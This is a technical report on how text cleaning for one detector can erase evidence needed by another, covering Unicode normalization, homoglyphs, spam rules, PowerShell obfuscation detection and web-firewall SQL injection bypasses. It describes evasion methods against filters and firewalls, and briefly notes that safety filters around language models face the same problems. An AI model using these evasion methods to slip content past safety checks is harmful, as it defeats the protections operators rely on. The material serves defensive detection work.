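# How text preprocessing for one detector can hide adversarial input from another

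## What text cleaning changes and what detectors look for

Text preprocessing, or text cleaning, converts incoming text into a simpler, more uniform form before a program analyses it. Spam filters, web firewalls, search engines and the safety filters around language models rely on it. Security systems usually clean text to counter adversarial input, which is text written to make an automated system misjudge it. An attacker may spell a forbidden word with unusual characters, and cleaning restores the ordinary spelling so that a filter can match it. But the unusual characters were also evidence that the word had been disguised, so a detector that looks for disguised words will find none if it runs after the same cleaning step.

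### How computers store text

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all current software follows, assigns every character a number called its code point, which programmers write in base 16 after the prefix U+. The small letter a is U+0061. Unicode has 1,114,112 code points. Version 18.0, released on 16 September 2026, assigns characters to 172,808 of them, by the count on the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026) blog page. To save or send text, a program turns the code points into bytes, usually with the UTF-8 encoding. UTF-8 uses one byte for a capital A, two for a pound sign and three for a euro sign (Di Cristofaro, *Data interference*, 2025).

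Different sequences of code points can look like the same word on screen. The letter é can be the single code point U+00E9 or a plain e followed by a combining accent, U+0301. Latin o, Cyrillic o and Greek omicron look alike in most fonts, but the Unicode Consortium gives them separate code points because they belong to different scripts and many older encodings already distinguished them. Characters that look alike but have different code points are called homoglyphs. Unicode also contains full-width letters, which are wide versions of Latin letters taken from East Asian encodings, and format characters (category Cf), which are usually invisible and affect how text is laid out or joined. Some format characters take up no space, such as the zero-width space, U+200B.

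Each a in "Canapé" can be Latin or Cyrillic, and the é can be one code point or two, so the word has eight encodings that look identical in most fonts. An optional zero-width space in each of the five gaps between the letters raises the number to 256. A program that compares code points treats each encoding as a different word.

### The cleaning steps

Lowercasing replaces each capital with its small counterpart. It works within a script, so a Cyrillic capital becomes a Cyrillic small letter.

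Unicode normalization converts equivalent character sequences to a single form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as the two ways of encoding é, represent the same character and should look and behave the same. Compatibility equivalence is looser and links characters that share an identity but may look or behave differently, such as a full-width letter and the ordinary one, or the fraction ¼ and the sequence 1/4.

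There are four normalization forms:

- NFD breaks every character into its canonical parts and puts combining marks into a fixed order.
- NFC does the same and then recombines the parts where a single code point exists.
- NFKD breaks characters apart using the compatibility mappings as well.
- NFKC does what NFKD does and then recombines.

Any chain of normalizations that includes NFKC or NFKD has the effect of a compatibility normalization, so running NFC afterwards does not restore full-width letters. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying these two forms blindly to arbitrary text. It compares them to case mappings, which help a program find the core meaning but also change what the writer wrote.

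Confusable folding uses a table to replace homoglyphs with the letters they resemble. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also called UTS #39, defines the reference procedure. For left-to-right text, the procedure converts the string to NFD, removes all characters that Unicode classes as ignorable by default (including zero-width characters), replaces each remaining character with its prototype from the table, and applies NFD again. Text with right-to-left letters must be reordered first. Two strings are confusable if the procedure gives the same result for both. The standard's example is "paypal" and a copy in which a Cyrillic letter, U+0430, replaces a Latin a.

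Stripping deletes chosen characters, typically the format characters. Whitespace collapsing replaces a run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with a single space.

The table shows what each step does on its own to one spelling of "Canapé". This spelling has a capital C, a Cyrillic а (U+0430) as the first a, a zero-width space after the n, a full-width a (U+FF41) as the second a, and an é stored as a single code point. The word has six visible letters and seven code points.

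| Step | What it changes | What it leaves | Code points afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercasing | C becomes c | Accent, Cyrillic а, full-width a, zero-width space | 7 |
| NFC | Nothing | Everything | 7 |
| NFD | é becomes e plus U+0301 | Capital, Cyrillic а, full-width a, zero-width space | 8 |
| NFKC | Full-width a becomes an ordinary a | Capital, accent, Cyrillic а, zero-width space | 7 |
| NFKD | Full-width a becomes an ordinary a; é becomes e plus U+0301 | Capital, Cyrillic а, zero-width space | 8 |
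| Confusable folding (UTS #39) | Cyrillic а and full-width a become ordinary letters; the zero-width space disappears; é becomes e plus U+0301 | Capital, and the accent as a separate mark | 7 |
| Stripping of format characters | The zero-width space disappears | Capital, accent, Cyrillic а, full-width a | 6 |
| Whitespace collapsing | Nothing | Everything | 7 |

NFKC handles fewer odd characters than developers often assume. It turns full-width letters into ordinary ones, but it does not replace Cyrillic look-alikes, since a Cyrillic а is a different letter and not a variant of the Latin one. It also leaves zero-width spaces (U+200B) in place, because they have no decomposition. Whitespace collapsing misses them too, because Unicode does not class U+200B as white space, despite its name.

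A pipeline that lowercases text, applies NFKC and strips format characters leaves a Cyrillic letter inside "canapé" unchanged, so a rule for that word fails to match. Adding confusable folding replaces the letter but leaves the é as an e followed by a combining accent, so the filter's word list has to go through the same procedure or the comparison fails again.

The order of folding and normalization also matters. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, found 31 characters that the folding table and NFKC map to different results. For example, the table maps the long s (ſ, U+017F) to f because they look alike, while NFKC maps it to s because it is an old form of that letter. A pipeline that folds before it normalizes will turn "teſt" into "teft".

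Aggressive cleaning also damages legitimate text. The zero-width space marks where a line may break in languages that put no visible spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer, as the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains. Removing the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) from the Persian word for "a letter" changes its meaning to "names of", and UTS #39 uses this pair to show why banning such characters outright does harm. Many emoji also depend on a zero-width joiner. The face with spiral eyes, for example, is encoded as a face, a joiner and a dizzy symbol, so a filter that strips the joiner leaves two separate pictures.

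Under clause C7 of the Unicode Consortium's *The Unicode Standard* (2025), a program that claims to preserve a text's interpretation may replace characters only with canonical equivalents. NFC and NFD make only such replacements. Replacing characters with compatibility equivalents counts as modifying the text, and so does deleting characters that the program cannot interpret. Programs may make these changes knowingly, but the output is then a different text. In this report, a view is any version of an input. The raw text is the input exactly as it arrived, and a normalized view is the result of applying a cleaning step to it.

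### Which Unicode documents are current

Security guides still refer readers to UTR #36, *Unicode Security Considerations*, which the Unicode Consortium has not maintained since 2014 and does not plan to update. UTS #39, UTS #55 on source code, and newer versions of UAX #31 on identifiers have replaced parts of it. A notice on the report's page warns that its recommendations may conflict with those documents or be misleading in other ways. Yet the current UTS #39 still tells readers to be familiar with UTR #36 before continuing.

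The current version of UTS #39 is 18.0.0, dated 27 August 2026. The Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) listed little change to the text beyond a clarified term and the removal of some outdated passages. The standard is of limited use for building a filter because it covers identifiers such as user names and domain names, not running prose, and because its folding procedure deliberately merges distinct characters, such as turning the digit 1 into a small l. The consortium describes the result as "not intended for display" and likens it to a hash code, a value used only for comparison. The results can also change between Unicode versions, so a system that stores them has to compute them again after an upgrade. Normalization is much more stable, since the consortium guarantees that assigned characters will normalize the same way in all future versions.

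Version 18.0 of the main standard also has new advice on variation selectors, invisible characters that choose between versions of a symbol. It recommends that software make improper uses of them visible because, as the Unicode Consortium notes, researchers have shown that sequences of these characters can be used to attack AI applications. Variation selectors are not classed as format characters (Cf), so a filter that strips only that category lets them through.

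### Two kinds of detector

A content detector classifies a text by what it means or by who wrote it. Examples include keyword rules, spam filters, detectors of AI-written text and most guard models, which are separate models that screen a language model's input or output. Cleaning helps content detectors because spelling variants are noise for them. A keyword rule would need 256 entries to cover the encodings of "Canapé" counted above, but only one after folding. Cleaning also helps a trained classifier, which has probably seen the ordinary spelling many times in training and the odd ones rarely or never.

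A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. An unusual character can make it split a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, and different models may split the same text differently. Di Cristofaro measured a related effect in software that linguists use to count words, using a short sentence with emoji and homoglyphs. A human reader would count eight tokens, but one program counted nine and two others counted thirteen. These programs work differently from language model tokenizers, so the figures do not carry over, but the cause is the same. Both kinds of software process code points rather than the shapes a reader sees.

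A manipulation detector looks for signs that someone has tampered with the characters, whatever the text is about. A simple detector counts format characters. A more refined one uses the mixed-script test in UTS #39. Unicode records which scripts use each character, and the test checks whether any single script is common to every character in a string, ignoring characters that all scripts share, such as punctuation. If there is no common script, the string is mixed. "Canapé" written with a Latin C and a Cyrillic а fails because no script contains both letters. Japanese ordinarily combines several scripts, but it passes because the test treats them as a single writing system.

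The test misses some lookalikes, such as a version of "scope" written entirely in Cyrillic letters, which passes as single-script text. Software can search for such lookalikes directly, but the consortium warns that this is likely to flag many legitimate strings, because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other.

The cleaning step that runs before a manipulation detector determines which evidence the detector loses. Lowercasing, stripping and all four normalization forms leave the Cyrillic а in place, so the mixed-script test still works after any of them. Confusable folding makes the whole word Latin, so the test can no longer detect the substitution. Stripping removes zero-width characters, which can still be counted after NFKC. NFKC does remove the evidence of full-width letters, which NFC preserves. A defender therefore has to know which operation ran and which traces each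 later detector depends on, not just that the pipeline "normalizes its input".

### How to measure a detector

Most trained detectors give each text a score and flag the text if its score is above a threshold set by an operator. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.5, a detector flags 50 of 1,000 harmless messages and 90 of 100 attacks. Its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 5%. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks that it flags, is 90%. For a detector of AI-written text, the FPR is the share of human texts that it flags, and the TPR is the share of AI texts that it flags.

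Raising or lowering the threshold moves both figures in the same direction, so detectors are hard to compare when their operators have chosen different thresholds. Researchers therefore often fix the FPR in advance. If the operator raises the threshold until only 10 of the 1,000 harmless messages trigger an alarm, and the detector then catches 60 of the 100 attacks, its TPR at 1% FPR is 60%.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless message, with ties counting as half. The test set contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. If the attack has the higher score in 96,000 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.96. Random guessing would give 0.5.

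The detector misses 40 of the 100 attacks at 1% FPR, despite its AUROC of 0.96. Even a 1% FPR can be too high where attacks are rare. A service that receives a million harmless messages and 100 attacks in a day would catch about 60 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms at that setting.

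## Lowercasing for a keyword rule removes the evidence of random capitals

Suppose a spam filter has two rules. A keyword rule looks for "free prize" in a lowercased copy of each message, so it also matches "Free Prize" and "FREE PRIZE". A casing rule counts the switches between small and capital letters inside words, since spammers sometimes scatter capitals to get past keyword lists. It counts seven switches in "fReE pRiZe", one between every pair of adjacent letters, and two in "Free Prize", one after each initial capital.

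If the filter lowercases each message before passing it to both rules, the keyword rule works as intended. But the casing rule counts zero switches between upper and lower case, whether or not the original message had random capitals, so it never raises an alarm. The same conflict can arise in web firewalls, which often lowercase requests by default, and in detectors of AI-written text, which researchers have attacked with random capitals.

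### Why a better detector does not help

Call the original message x, the attacker's manipulation a, and the cleaning step f. In the spam example, a scatters capitals and f lowercases, so

f(a(x)) = f(x)

A detector that reads only the cleaned text gives a tampered copy and its original the same score, so at any threshold it flags both or neither. Suppose an operator makes a tampered copy of each of 1,000 ordinary messages. If the detector flags 20 of the originals, it also flags their 20 copies, so its detection rate and false-positive rate are both 2%. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. A larger model or more training data would not change this, because the two inputs are identical when they reach the detector.

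For the keyword rule, the whole purpose of cleaning is to make a disguised message identical to its original. Messages with different words remain different. Attackers seldom disguise harmless messages, so a keyword rule may still catch most disguised spam by its wording, but it cannot distinguish a disguised message from a plain one with the same words.

The equation holds for English letters but can fail for others. GoSecure's *Unicode for Security Professionals* shows that several programming languages capitalize the German letter ß as SS. Lowercasing then gives ss, so "straße" becomes "strasse", which leaves a trace of the manipulation.

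The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, makes the argument more general. Let X be the raw text and Y the answer to some question about it, such as whether someone scattered capitals in it. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures, in bits, how much the text reduces uncertainty about the answer. For any cleaning step that works from the text alone,

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin for each message and scatters capitals in it if the coin lands heads. Before anyone reads the message, there is one bit of uncertainty about the toss. Reading the raw text removes nearly all of that uncertainty, because ordinary messages rarely look like "fReE pRiZe", but reading the lowercased text removes none, because it is the same whether the coin landed heads or tails. In real traffic, the words left after lowercasing do carry some information about tampering,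 because attackers disguise some kinds of message more than others.

Cleaning loses nothing, and the two sides of the inequality are equal, when all the raw texts that clean to the same result give the same probabilities for Y. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) worked out this condition for data compression in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*. They define which inputs are equivalent, and call a prediction task invariant if equivalent inputs always give the same probabilities for its answer. A maximal invariant is a function that gives two inputs the same output exactly when they are equivalent. They show that the best predictor using only this output does as well on every invariant task as the best predictor using the full input.

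Their example is a series of coin tosses. Someone who asks only questions that ignore the order of the tosses can keep the number of heads and throw the rest away. But no one can tell from the number of heads whether they came in one long run.

Lowercasing is a maximal invariant of English text under changes of case, meaning that two texts become the same string exactly when they differ only in capitals. It maps all 512 possible casings of the nine letters in "free prize" to one string. If an attacker picks a casing at random, lowercasing discards nine bits of information. A rule that checks whether the message advertises a prize does not need those bits, but the casing rule uses only them. Capitals occasionally affect meaning too, as with "Polish" and "polish".

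The inequality limits only what the best possible detector could do. Real detectors use just part of the available information, so cleaning can still improve them.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A service receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000, or 1%, are attacks. Many case switches occur in 60% of the attacks and 2% of the other messages, which makes 600 attacks and 1,980 other messages. The probability that a message with many switches is an attack is

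600 / (600 + 1,980) ≈ 23%

That probability is too low to justify blocking the message, but high enough to justify checking it. The service would find 600 of the 1,000 attacks by checking these 2,580 messages. After lowercasing, every message has zero switches, so all of them have the same 1% probability of being an attack. If the service then checked 2,580 random messages, it would find about 26 attacks.

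### Letter case as evidence in PowerShell

The best measurements of letter case as evidence come from PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line shell and scripting language. PowerShell ignores letter case in commands, so an attacker can capitalize letters at random without changing what a command does. This kind of rewriting, called obfuscation, defeats case-sensitive signatures, the fixed patterns that a security product searches for.

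In *Revoke-Obfuscation* (2017), Bohannon and Holmes argued that defenders should treat obfuscation itself as a signal, because obfuscated code looks nothing like regular code. They collected about 408,000 PowerShell scripts and modules and built a labelled set of 5,674 clean and 5,590 obfuscated files. A simple comparison of character frequencies found only 37% of the obfuscated files, although 89% of the files it flagged were obfuscated. They also used PowerShell's parser to compute 4,098 features of each script, including letter-case statistics for each type of code element. A classifier trained on these features reached 96% accuracy.

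Those results support keeping the raw script, but they do not show how much letter case contributed, because Bohannon and Holmes did not test the classifier without it. They also generated about 4,200 of the obfuscated files with three public tools, so the accuracy may be lower against an attacker who uses other methods.

Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2018) ran the direct comparison in *Detecting Malicious PowerShell Commands using Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to separate malicious commands from clean ones, representing each character as 62 numbers. The first 61 identified the character regardless of case, and the last, the case bit, was 1 for a capital English letter and 0 otherwise. They also trained the same network without the case bit, which amounts to giving it lowercased text.

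Their dataset had 66,388 distinct commands. The malicious commands for training came from malware they ran in an isolated environment. For the final test, they used 471 malicious commands supplied by Microsoft's security experts and 12,004 clean ones from Microsoft's corporate network. They also cross-validated on the training data by training on one half, testing on the other, and then swapping the halves. The table shows the share of malicious commands that each version caught.

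| False-positive rate | Cross-validation, with case bit | Cross-validation, without | Final test, with case bit | Final test, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.01% | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The AUROC in cross-validation was 0.988 with the case bit and 0.987 without it, so an operator looking only at AUROC could conclude that letter case hardly matters. But at a false-positive rate of 0.01% in the final test, the version with the case bit detected 16 percentage points more of the malicious commands, or about 75 of 471. The size of that gap is uncertain because 0.01% of 12,004 clean commands allows only one false alarm, so a single odd clean command could move the threshold a lot. Still, the version with the case bit did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other.

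Detection did not require letter case, though. A simpler model based on three-character sequences had no case bit and caught 66% at the strictest setting. Combining it with the network raised the figure to 72%. Hendler and colleagues examined the commands that the simpler model missed but the combination caught, and found that a few contained random strings alternating between lowercase and capital letters. The network could detect this pattern using the case bit.

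The researchers also used case-insensitive comparison to find duplicates. They kept one command from each group that differed only in letter case, so that near-copies would not appear in both the training and the validation data. They preserved letter case for classification.

*Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models* (Outrata, Polak and Kopp, 2024) describes a model trained at Cisco to find obfuscated commands for PowerShell and four other Windows programs. It found a command from Raspberry Robin, a worm that spreads through external drives. A published detection pattern for the worm looks for "http:" in lowercase, but the command had scattered capitals in that word and ran its options together. Lowercasing the command would have let the pattern match that word, but it would also have removed one of the clues that the model could use.

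On a test set with about ten ordinary commands for every obfuscated one, nearly all of the model's alarms were correct. The researchers then ran it on 24 million commands from three days of real logs, where they estimated that about one in 300,000 was obfuscated. Of its 769 alarms, 38 (about 5%) were for obfuscated malicious commands. Another 148 were for commands that were obfuscated but harmless, for example because an administrator had used many escape characters. Strange formatting is therefore evidence of tampering, but it does not prove an attack.

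Outrata and colleagues trained the model further on about 1,700 examples, most of which they had labelled by hand from those logs. On four new days, 64 of its 91 alarms (about 70%) were for malicious commands. The researchers labelled only the commands that the model had flagged, so the figures do not measure how many attacks it missed. They also did not test the model without letter case.

Their preprocessing did replace internet addresses, dates, numbers and similar items with general labels such as [DATE], because the exact values do not help to detect obfuscation. When an attacker had obfuscated one of these items, the replacement pattern did not match it, so the original characters stayed in place. Hendler and colleagues had instead collapsed every run of white space into one space, which would have erased the odd spacing that helped the Cisco model detect some Raspberry Robin commands.

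Security teams also write casing rules by hand. Counting switches alone works poorly on code, because programmers often join words with capitals. "DownloadString", an ordinary PowerShell method name, has three switches in 13 adjacent pairs. tlansec (2022), in *Casing anomaly YARA rule*, instead uses a list of normal spellings. YARA is a language for describing patterns in files, and this rule concerns the Windows registry entry that lists programs to start at login. The rule searches for the entry's path in any casing and raises an alarm only if the file contains none of six usual spellings, so one normal spelling anywhere in the file suppresses the alarm. The rule needs both the case-insensitive match and the original characters.

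Florian Roth wrote another such rule for PowerShell. MalwareBazaar, a public database of malware samples, lists 145 matches for it between May 2020 and May 2022. The rule matches real malware, but a malware database cannot show how often the rule would flag harmless files.

Two rules in Sigma, a common format for rules that search logs, treat case differently for the same string, "Net.WebClient", which PowerShell scripts use to download files. *Suspicious PowerShell Download and Execute Pattern*, on detection.fyi, includes a comment asking users to make sure that their system ignores case. Rulehound's *Net WebClient Casing Anomalies* describes a rule that looks for unusual casing. That rule would seem impossible, because strings in Sigma rules ignore case by default, according to documentation from the security software company Tenzir.

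The casing rule avoids this problem by searching for encoded text. Attackers often encode commands in base64, which represents data with 64 printable characters and treats capital and small letters as different values. In base64, "net" becomes "bmV0" and "nEt" becomes "bkV0". These still differ after lowercasing because one has an m where the other has a k.

### Three ways lowercasing can fail

Lowercasing a message removes the switches between upper and lower case, and no change to a later detector can recover them. The system can avoid this loss by running the casing rule before lowercasing, or by counting the switches when the message arrives and storing the count with it.

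A different failure occurs when the detector and the system it protects receive different text, such as when a filter checks a lowercased copy and the language model behind it receives the original. Lowercasing probably changes the meaning of "fReE pRiZe" very little, but it corrupts base64. The word "hello" is "aGVsbG8=" in base64, and the lowercased version, "agvsbg8=", decodes to five bytes of nonsense. A filter that lowercases before it decodes would therefore inspect nonsense, while the program behind it could decode the original correctly. The raw text still contains the evidence, so the filter needs to decode before it lowercases. Hendler and colleagues decoded base64 commands before they normalized anything else.

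Cleaning can also create content that was not in the input. The Kelvin sign (U+212A) looks like a capital K but has its own code point. Scherer (2003) explained on the Unicode mailing list that the separate code point exists so that text can be converted to and from older encodings one character at a time. The Unicode data he quoted gives the ordinary small k (U+006B) as the Kelvin sign's lowercase form. If a filter checks for "kitten" and a later component lowercases the text, a version that begins with the Kelvin sign passes the filter and then becomes "kitten".

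GoSecure found only two characters outside ASCII (the basic set of 128 characters that includes the English letters) that produce ASCII letters when lowercased. They are the Kelvin sign and the Turkish capital İ, which becomes an i followed by a combining dot. GoSecure also lists 17 non-ASCII characters that produce ASCII letters when uppercased, and counts 610 that NFKC turns into ASCII.

A program may also lowercase text without the programmer explicitly telling it to. For example, the standard URL parsers in Python and Microsoft's .NET lowercase the host name. GoSecure notes that the .NET behaviour becomes a security problem only if another parser has already checked the name.

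In December 2019 the developers of Django (2019), a web framework, fixed a flaw of this kind in its password-reset form. The form ignored letter case when it looked up the account for an email address. An attacker could enter an address with special Unicode characters that differed from a user's address but matched it after lowercasing. The form then sent the reset message to the address the attacker had typed, so the attacker could take over the account.

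Lowercasing had created a false match, but the attack also depended on the form using the lowercased address to find the account and the raw address to send the message. The developers adopted the stricter method that UTR #36 recommends for case-insensitive comparison of two identifiers. They also changed the form to send the message to the address stored with the account, so that an attacker would no longer receive the reset link if a false match occurred.

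## A web firewall that deleted the attack before checking for it

Like Django's reset form, web application firewalls handle two versions of the same input. They inspect a cleaned copy of each request and, if they find nothing wrong, pass the original to the website. ModSecurity is an open-source firewall of this kind, and the OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free collection of rules for it. The CRS's *Making Rules* explains that each rule specifies which part of the request to read, how to clean it, what to look for, and what to do if it matches. ModSecurity calls a cleaning function a transformation.

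### From fixed cleaning to a choice for each rule

Version 1 of ModSecurity ran the same transformations on all input, in the same order. Its designer, Ivan Ristić, explained why he disliked this in *ModSecurity 2*, a blog post that the security company LevelBlue now hosts. Fixed transformations saved users from thinking about evasion, but some rules needed an unusual transformation first. The right transformations also depended on how the application would use the text, and a wrong one could help attackers avoid detection.

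Version 2 let each rule choose from 19 functions, including lowercasing, removing white space, replacing database comments and decoding base64. It had separate functions for tidying file paths on Windows and on other systems, which illustrates Ristić's point about context. Windows treats a backslash as a separator between folders, while on Linux it can be part of a file name. Administrators could also add their own functions. Ristić called version 2 better but harder to use.

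At first, version 2 still lowercased text, replaced null characters and compressed white space unless a rule specified otherwise. Anyone writing a rule to count random capitals would have had to turn off the lowercasing first. These defaults were gone by 2010, according to the manual quoted in LevelBlue's *Advanced Topic of the Week*.

ModSecurity applies transformations to a copy of the data and never alters the raw request, as documented in the version 2.1.4 manual reproduced in AskApache's *transformation functions*. If one rule lowercases a parameter, the next rule and the application can still read the original capitals.

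A rule can still lose evidence by accident, because an administrator can set a default list of transformations for all the rules that follow. A rule's own transformations are added to that list, so the rule's author may not know that the default list has already lowercased the text. LevelBlue advises against default lists and recommends starting every rule with t:none, which clears inherited transformations.

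The order of transformations also matters. Web pages can contain HTML entities, which are codes that stand for characters, such as `&#65;` for a capital A. As with base64, a rule should decode them before it lowercases the text. An example in *Making Rules* does the reverse. It starts with a simple rule and adds lowercasing, then white-space removal, then entity decoding, each to counter an evasion that an attacker might try. Because the final rule decodes last, encoded capitals and spaces appear only after the steps meant to handle them. A notice on the page says its content may be outdated.

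### How the attack disappeared

In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form or address, hoping the application will pass them to its database. A CRS rule for detecting these attacks searched for "union" followed by "select" within about 100 characters. Attackers combine these SQL keywords to add data from another table to a page's results.

Databases ignore comments, so an attacker can put one between two keywords to evade a pattern that matches them only side by side. The rule therefore replaced each comment with a space. It also decoded the text, lowercased it and compressed white space. LevelBlue published a log from August 2010 of a request with mixed capitals, a tab, extra spaces and a comment. The transformations turned it into plain lowercase text that the pattern matched.

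A second log from the same day showed how another request had evaded earlier versions of the rule set. Those versions read the whole web address as one string. The address had two parameters, which are named values that a browser sends to the application. The first opened a comment without closing it, and the second contained the attack.

| Stage | Effect on the address | Would the pattern match? |
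|---|---|---|
| Original address | None | No, because the keywords are in capitals |
| URL decoding | Percent codes become ordinary characters | No, for the same reason |
| HTML entity decoding | An encoded character becomes an ordinary one | No, for the same reason |
| Lowercasing | The keywords become lowercase | Yes |
| Comment replacement | Everything from the start of the comment onwards becomes one space | No, because the keywords have gone |
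| White-space compression | None | No |

ModSecurity applied the pattern only once, after the last transformation. By then the address ended at the first parameter.

The comment-replacement function treated an unclosed comment as running to the end of the text. But web applications normally split a URL into its parameters before using them, so a comment marker in the first value does not affect the second. LevelBlue calls this an impedance mismatch, meaning the firewall and the application process the same data differently.

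Unlike lowercasing, this cleaning step removed the malicious words themselves, so even a content detector could not find them. ModSecurity still had the raw request, but the rule checked only the final version of its own copy.

### The same function failed again

By the time of the 2010 post, the rule read each parameter value separately, so a comment opened in one value could no longer hide the next. But an attacker could still hide an attack within a single value. LevelBlue's *ModSecurity SQL Injection Challenge* describes a later contest in which more than 650 participants, counted by internet address, tried to get past the rules and extract information from test websites' databases.

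One successful entry, by Johannes Dahse, relied on the different kinds of comment in the MySQL database. Some end at the end of the line, while others continue until a closing marker. Dahse put the opening marker of a multi-line comment inside a one-line comment. MySQL ignored the marker along with the rest of that line and executed what came next. ModSecurity treated the marker as the start of a multi-line comment and deleted everything after it, including the second keyword.

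Ahmad Maulana combined an unclosed comment with another MySQL feature, a specially marked comment that developers use for MySQL-specific commands. MySQL executes the commands inside it, while other databases ignore them, so whether a firewall can safely delete the comment depends on which database the application uses.

Reading each value separately also had a weakness. A team from PT Research sent several parameters with the same name to a test site built with Microsoft's ASP.NET, which joins such values with commas. The firewall flagged none of the parts, but the application received them as a single string. The rule set already had a file that joined values in the same way, and the rules caught the requests once the organizers activated it.

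The firewall had therefore missed attacks both when it read the whole address, because the application split it, and when it read the values separately, because the application joined them. ModSecurity's *Reference Manual (v3.x)*, last edited in August 2025 and still marked as a draft, warns of two related problems. A few applications separate parameters with a semicolon instead of the usual ampersand, and the firewall cannot parse their requests properly unless the administrator changes a setting. Administrators can also limit how many parameters ModSecurity reads. An attacker could then hide an attack after the last parameter it reads, so the manual recommends a rule rejecting any request that reaches the limit.

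The organizers responded to the comment attacks in two ways. First, they added a manipulation detector, a rule that looks for comment markers in text that has only been URL-decoded, so the markers are still there. CRS rules add points to a request's score, and this rule added fewer than the one for "union" and "select" because a comment marker alone is weaker evidence of an attack.

### Checking every version with multiMatch

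The second response was to recommend multiMatch, a seldom used ModSecurity action, for keyword rules that replace comments. It applies a rule's pattern to the original text and again after each transformation that changes the text. In 2010 LevelBlue had tested it on the address with the unclosed comment. ModSecurity checked the original text, then the URL-decoded, entity-decoded and lowercased versions. The lowercased version contained both keywords in the form the pattern required, so the rule matched before ModSecurity deleted the comment.

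Each extra check takes time, though in that log each took about a microsecond, compared with tens of microseconds for the transformations. But the address was short and the pattern simple. Timings also varied a lot between examples, with the same five transformations taking 36 microseconds in the first 2010 log and 796 in a log from the contest. LevelBlue was more concerned about the pages a website sends back, because these are much longer than most requests. For these pages, it recommended using few transformations and writing patterns that accept both capital and small letters.

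Checking more versions also gives a pattern more chances to match harmless text. Suppose a rule has five transformations, and its pattern matches 0.1% of harmless requests in each of the six versions, counting the original. With multiMatch, the rule would flag between 0.1% and 0.6% of harmless requests, depending on how much the matches overlap. The increase may be small in practice, because ModSecurity skips the check after any transformation that changes nothing.

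The rule set therefore reserved multiMatch for a strict setting called PARANOID_MODE, meant for administrators who would accept more false positives in exchange for more aggressive detection. The setting also made many rules check more of the request, such as the whole address, which also caused extra false positives. LevelBlue did not publish false-positive rates for either change.

multiMatch can find only what appears in one of the versions that a rule produces. If a rule deletes a comment before decoding the text, for example, there is never a version that is decoded and still has the comment. All the versions also go through the same pattern, so a search for keywords will not notice random capitals even when it reads the original.

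### What the current rules do

CRS now has four paranoia levels in place of the single strict mode. OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* explains that the rules at level 1, the default, should cause few or no false positives, and that the developers accept missing some attacks. At level 4 the rules inspect every item and should miss nothing, but even a single harmless string can cause a false alarm. Some rules have "stricter siblings", copies with tighter limits that usually run only at a higher level.

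multiMatch is no longer confined to strict settings. Version 3.3.9 of the rule set, from the older 3.3 series, has a copyright notice that runs to 2026. Its SQL injection file, Debian's *REQUEST-942-APPLICATION-ATTACK-SQLI.conf*, begins with a level 1 rule that passes the text to libinjection, a library that recognizes SQL injection. This rule uses multiMatch with three transformations, so libinjection may check up to four versions of each value.

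The next 13 detection rules in the file start with t:none and then apply only URL decoding. Most of their patterns ignore letter case, so those rules don't need to lowercase the text, and none of the 13 deletes comments. The rule for "union" and "select" now allows any characters between the two words on the same line, including a comment. When a pattern allows for variation like this, the firewall doesn't need to remove it from the text first.

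Some rules still need their input heavily cleaned. *Making Rules* describes transformations as optional but recommends them to stop attackers from bypassing a rule. It counts about 35 transformation functions, up from the original 19, and notes that a rule against malicious scripts may use five or six.

The right amount of decoding is hard to choose. The address fragment `%2541` becomes `%41` when a program decodes it once and "A" when it decodes it twice. A firewall that decodes twice can expose an attack if the application also decodes twice, but otherwise it may check text that the application will never see. The release notes for CRS 4.13.0, which Linux Compatible reposted, list a fix for double decoding of the web address as a security change. Yet OWASP CRS also offers an optional plugin that at level 3 decodes data before the rules run, and at level 4 decodes it twice.

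### Raw and processed text in Suricata and SpamAssassin

Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks, lets rule authors choose between buffers, which are stored versions of part of a request. Suricata's *HTTP Keywords* describes these buffers. If a request asks for `//index.html`, http.uri contains `/index.html`, because Suricata reduces the two slashes to one, while http.uri.raw keeps both. A rule author can therefore use http.uri to find the file under either spelling and http.uri.raw to look for the double slash.

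Suricata has a similar pair of buffers for the name of the website. The text in http.host is always lowercase, and Suricata no longer accepts the "ignore case" option for it. A rule meant to detect random capitals has to use http.host.raw, which also keeps the port number that http.host leaves out.

Even the raw buffers are not exact copies of the request. http.uri.raw stops at the first space, so if an address contains a space, the part after it ends up in the buffer for the protocol version. The documentation describes http.host.raw as unnormalized but also says it may have some normalization applied.

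The same rule can behave differently depending on which buffer it checks. According to Debian's *differences-from-snort.rst*, Suricata measures the length of the normalized address by default, while Snort, a similar program, measures the raw one. So `//index.html` has 11 characters in Suricata and 12 in Snort. A team that moves a length rule from one program to the other has to specify whether the rule applies to the raw or the normalized address.

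SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, offers rule writers three types of rule for message content. Its wiki explains the first two in detail.

| Rule type | Email encoding | HTML | White space | Text checked at one time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| body | Decoded | Converted to the text a reader sees | Collapsed to single spaces | One paragraph |
| rawbody | Decoded | Left in place | Kept | A chunk of 1–4 kB |
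| full | Not decoded | Left in place | Kept | The whole message, including headers |

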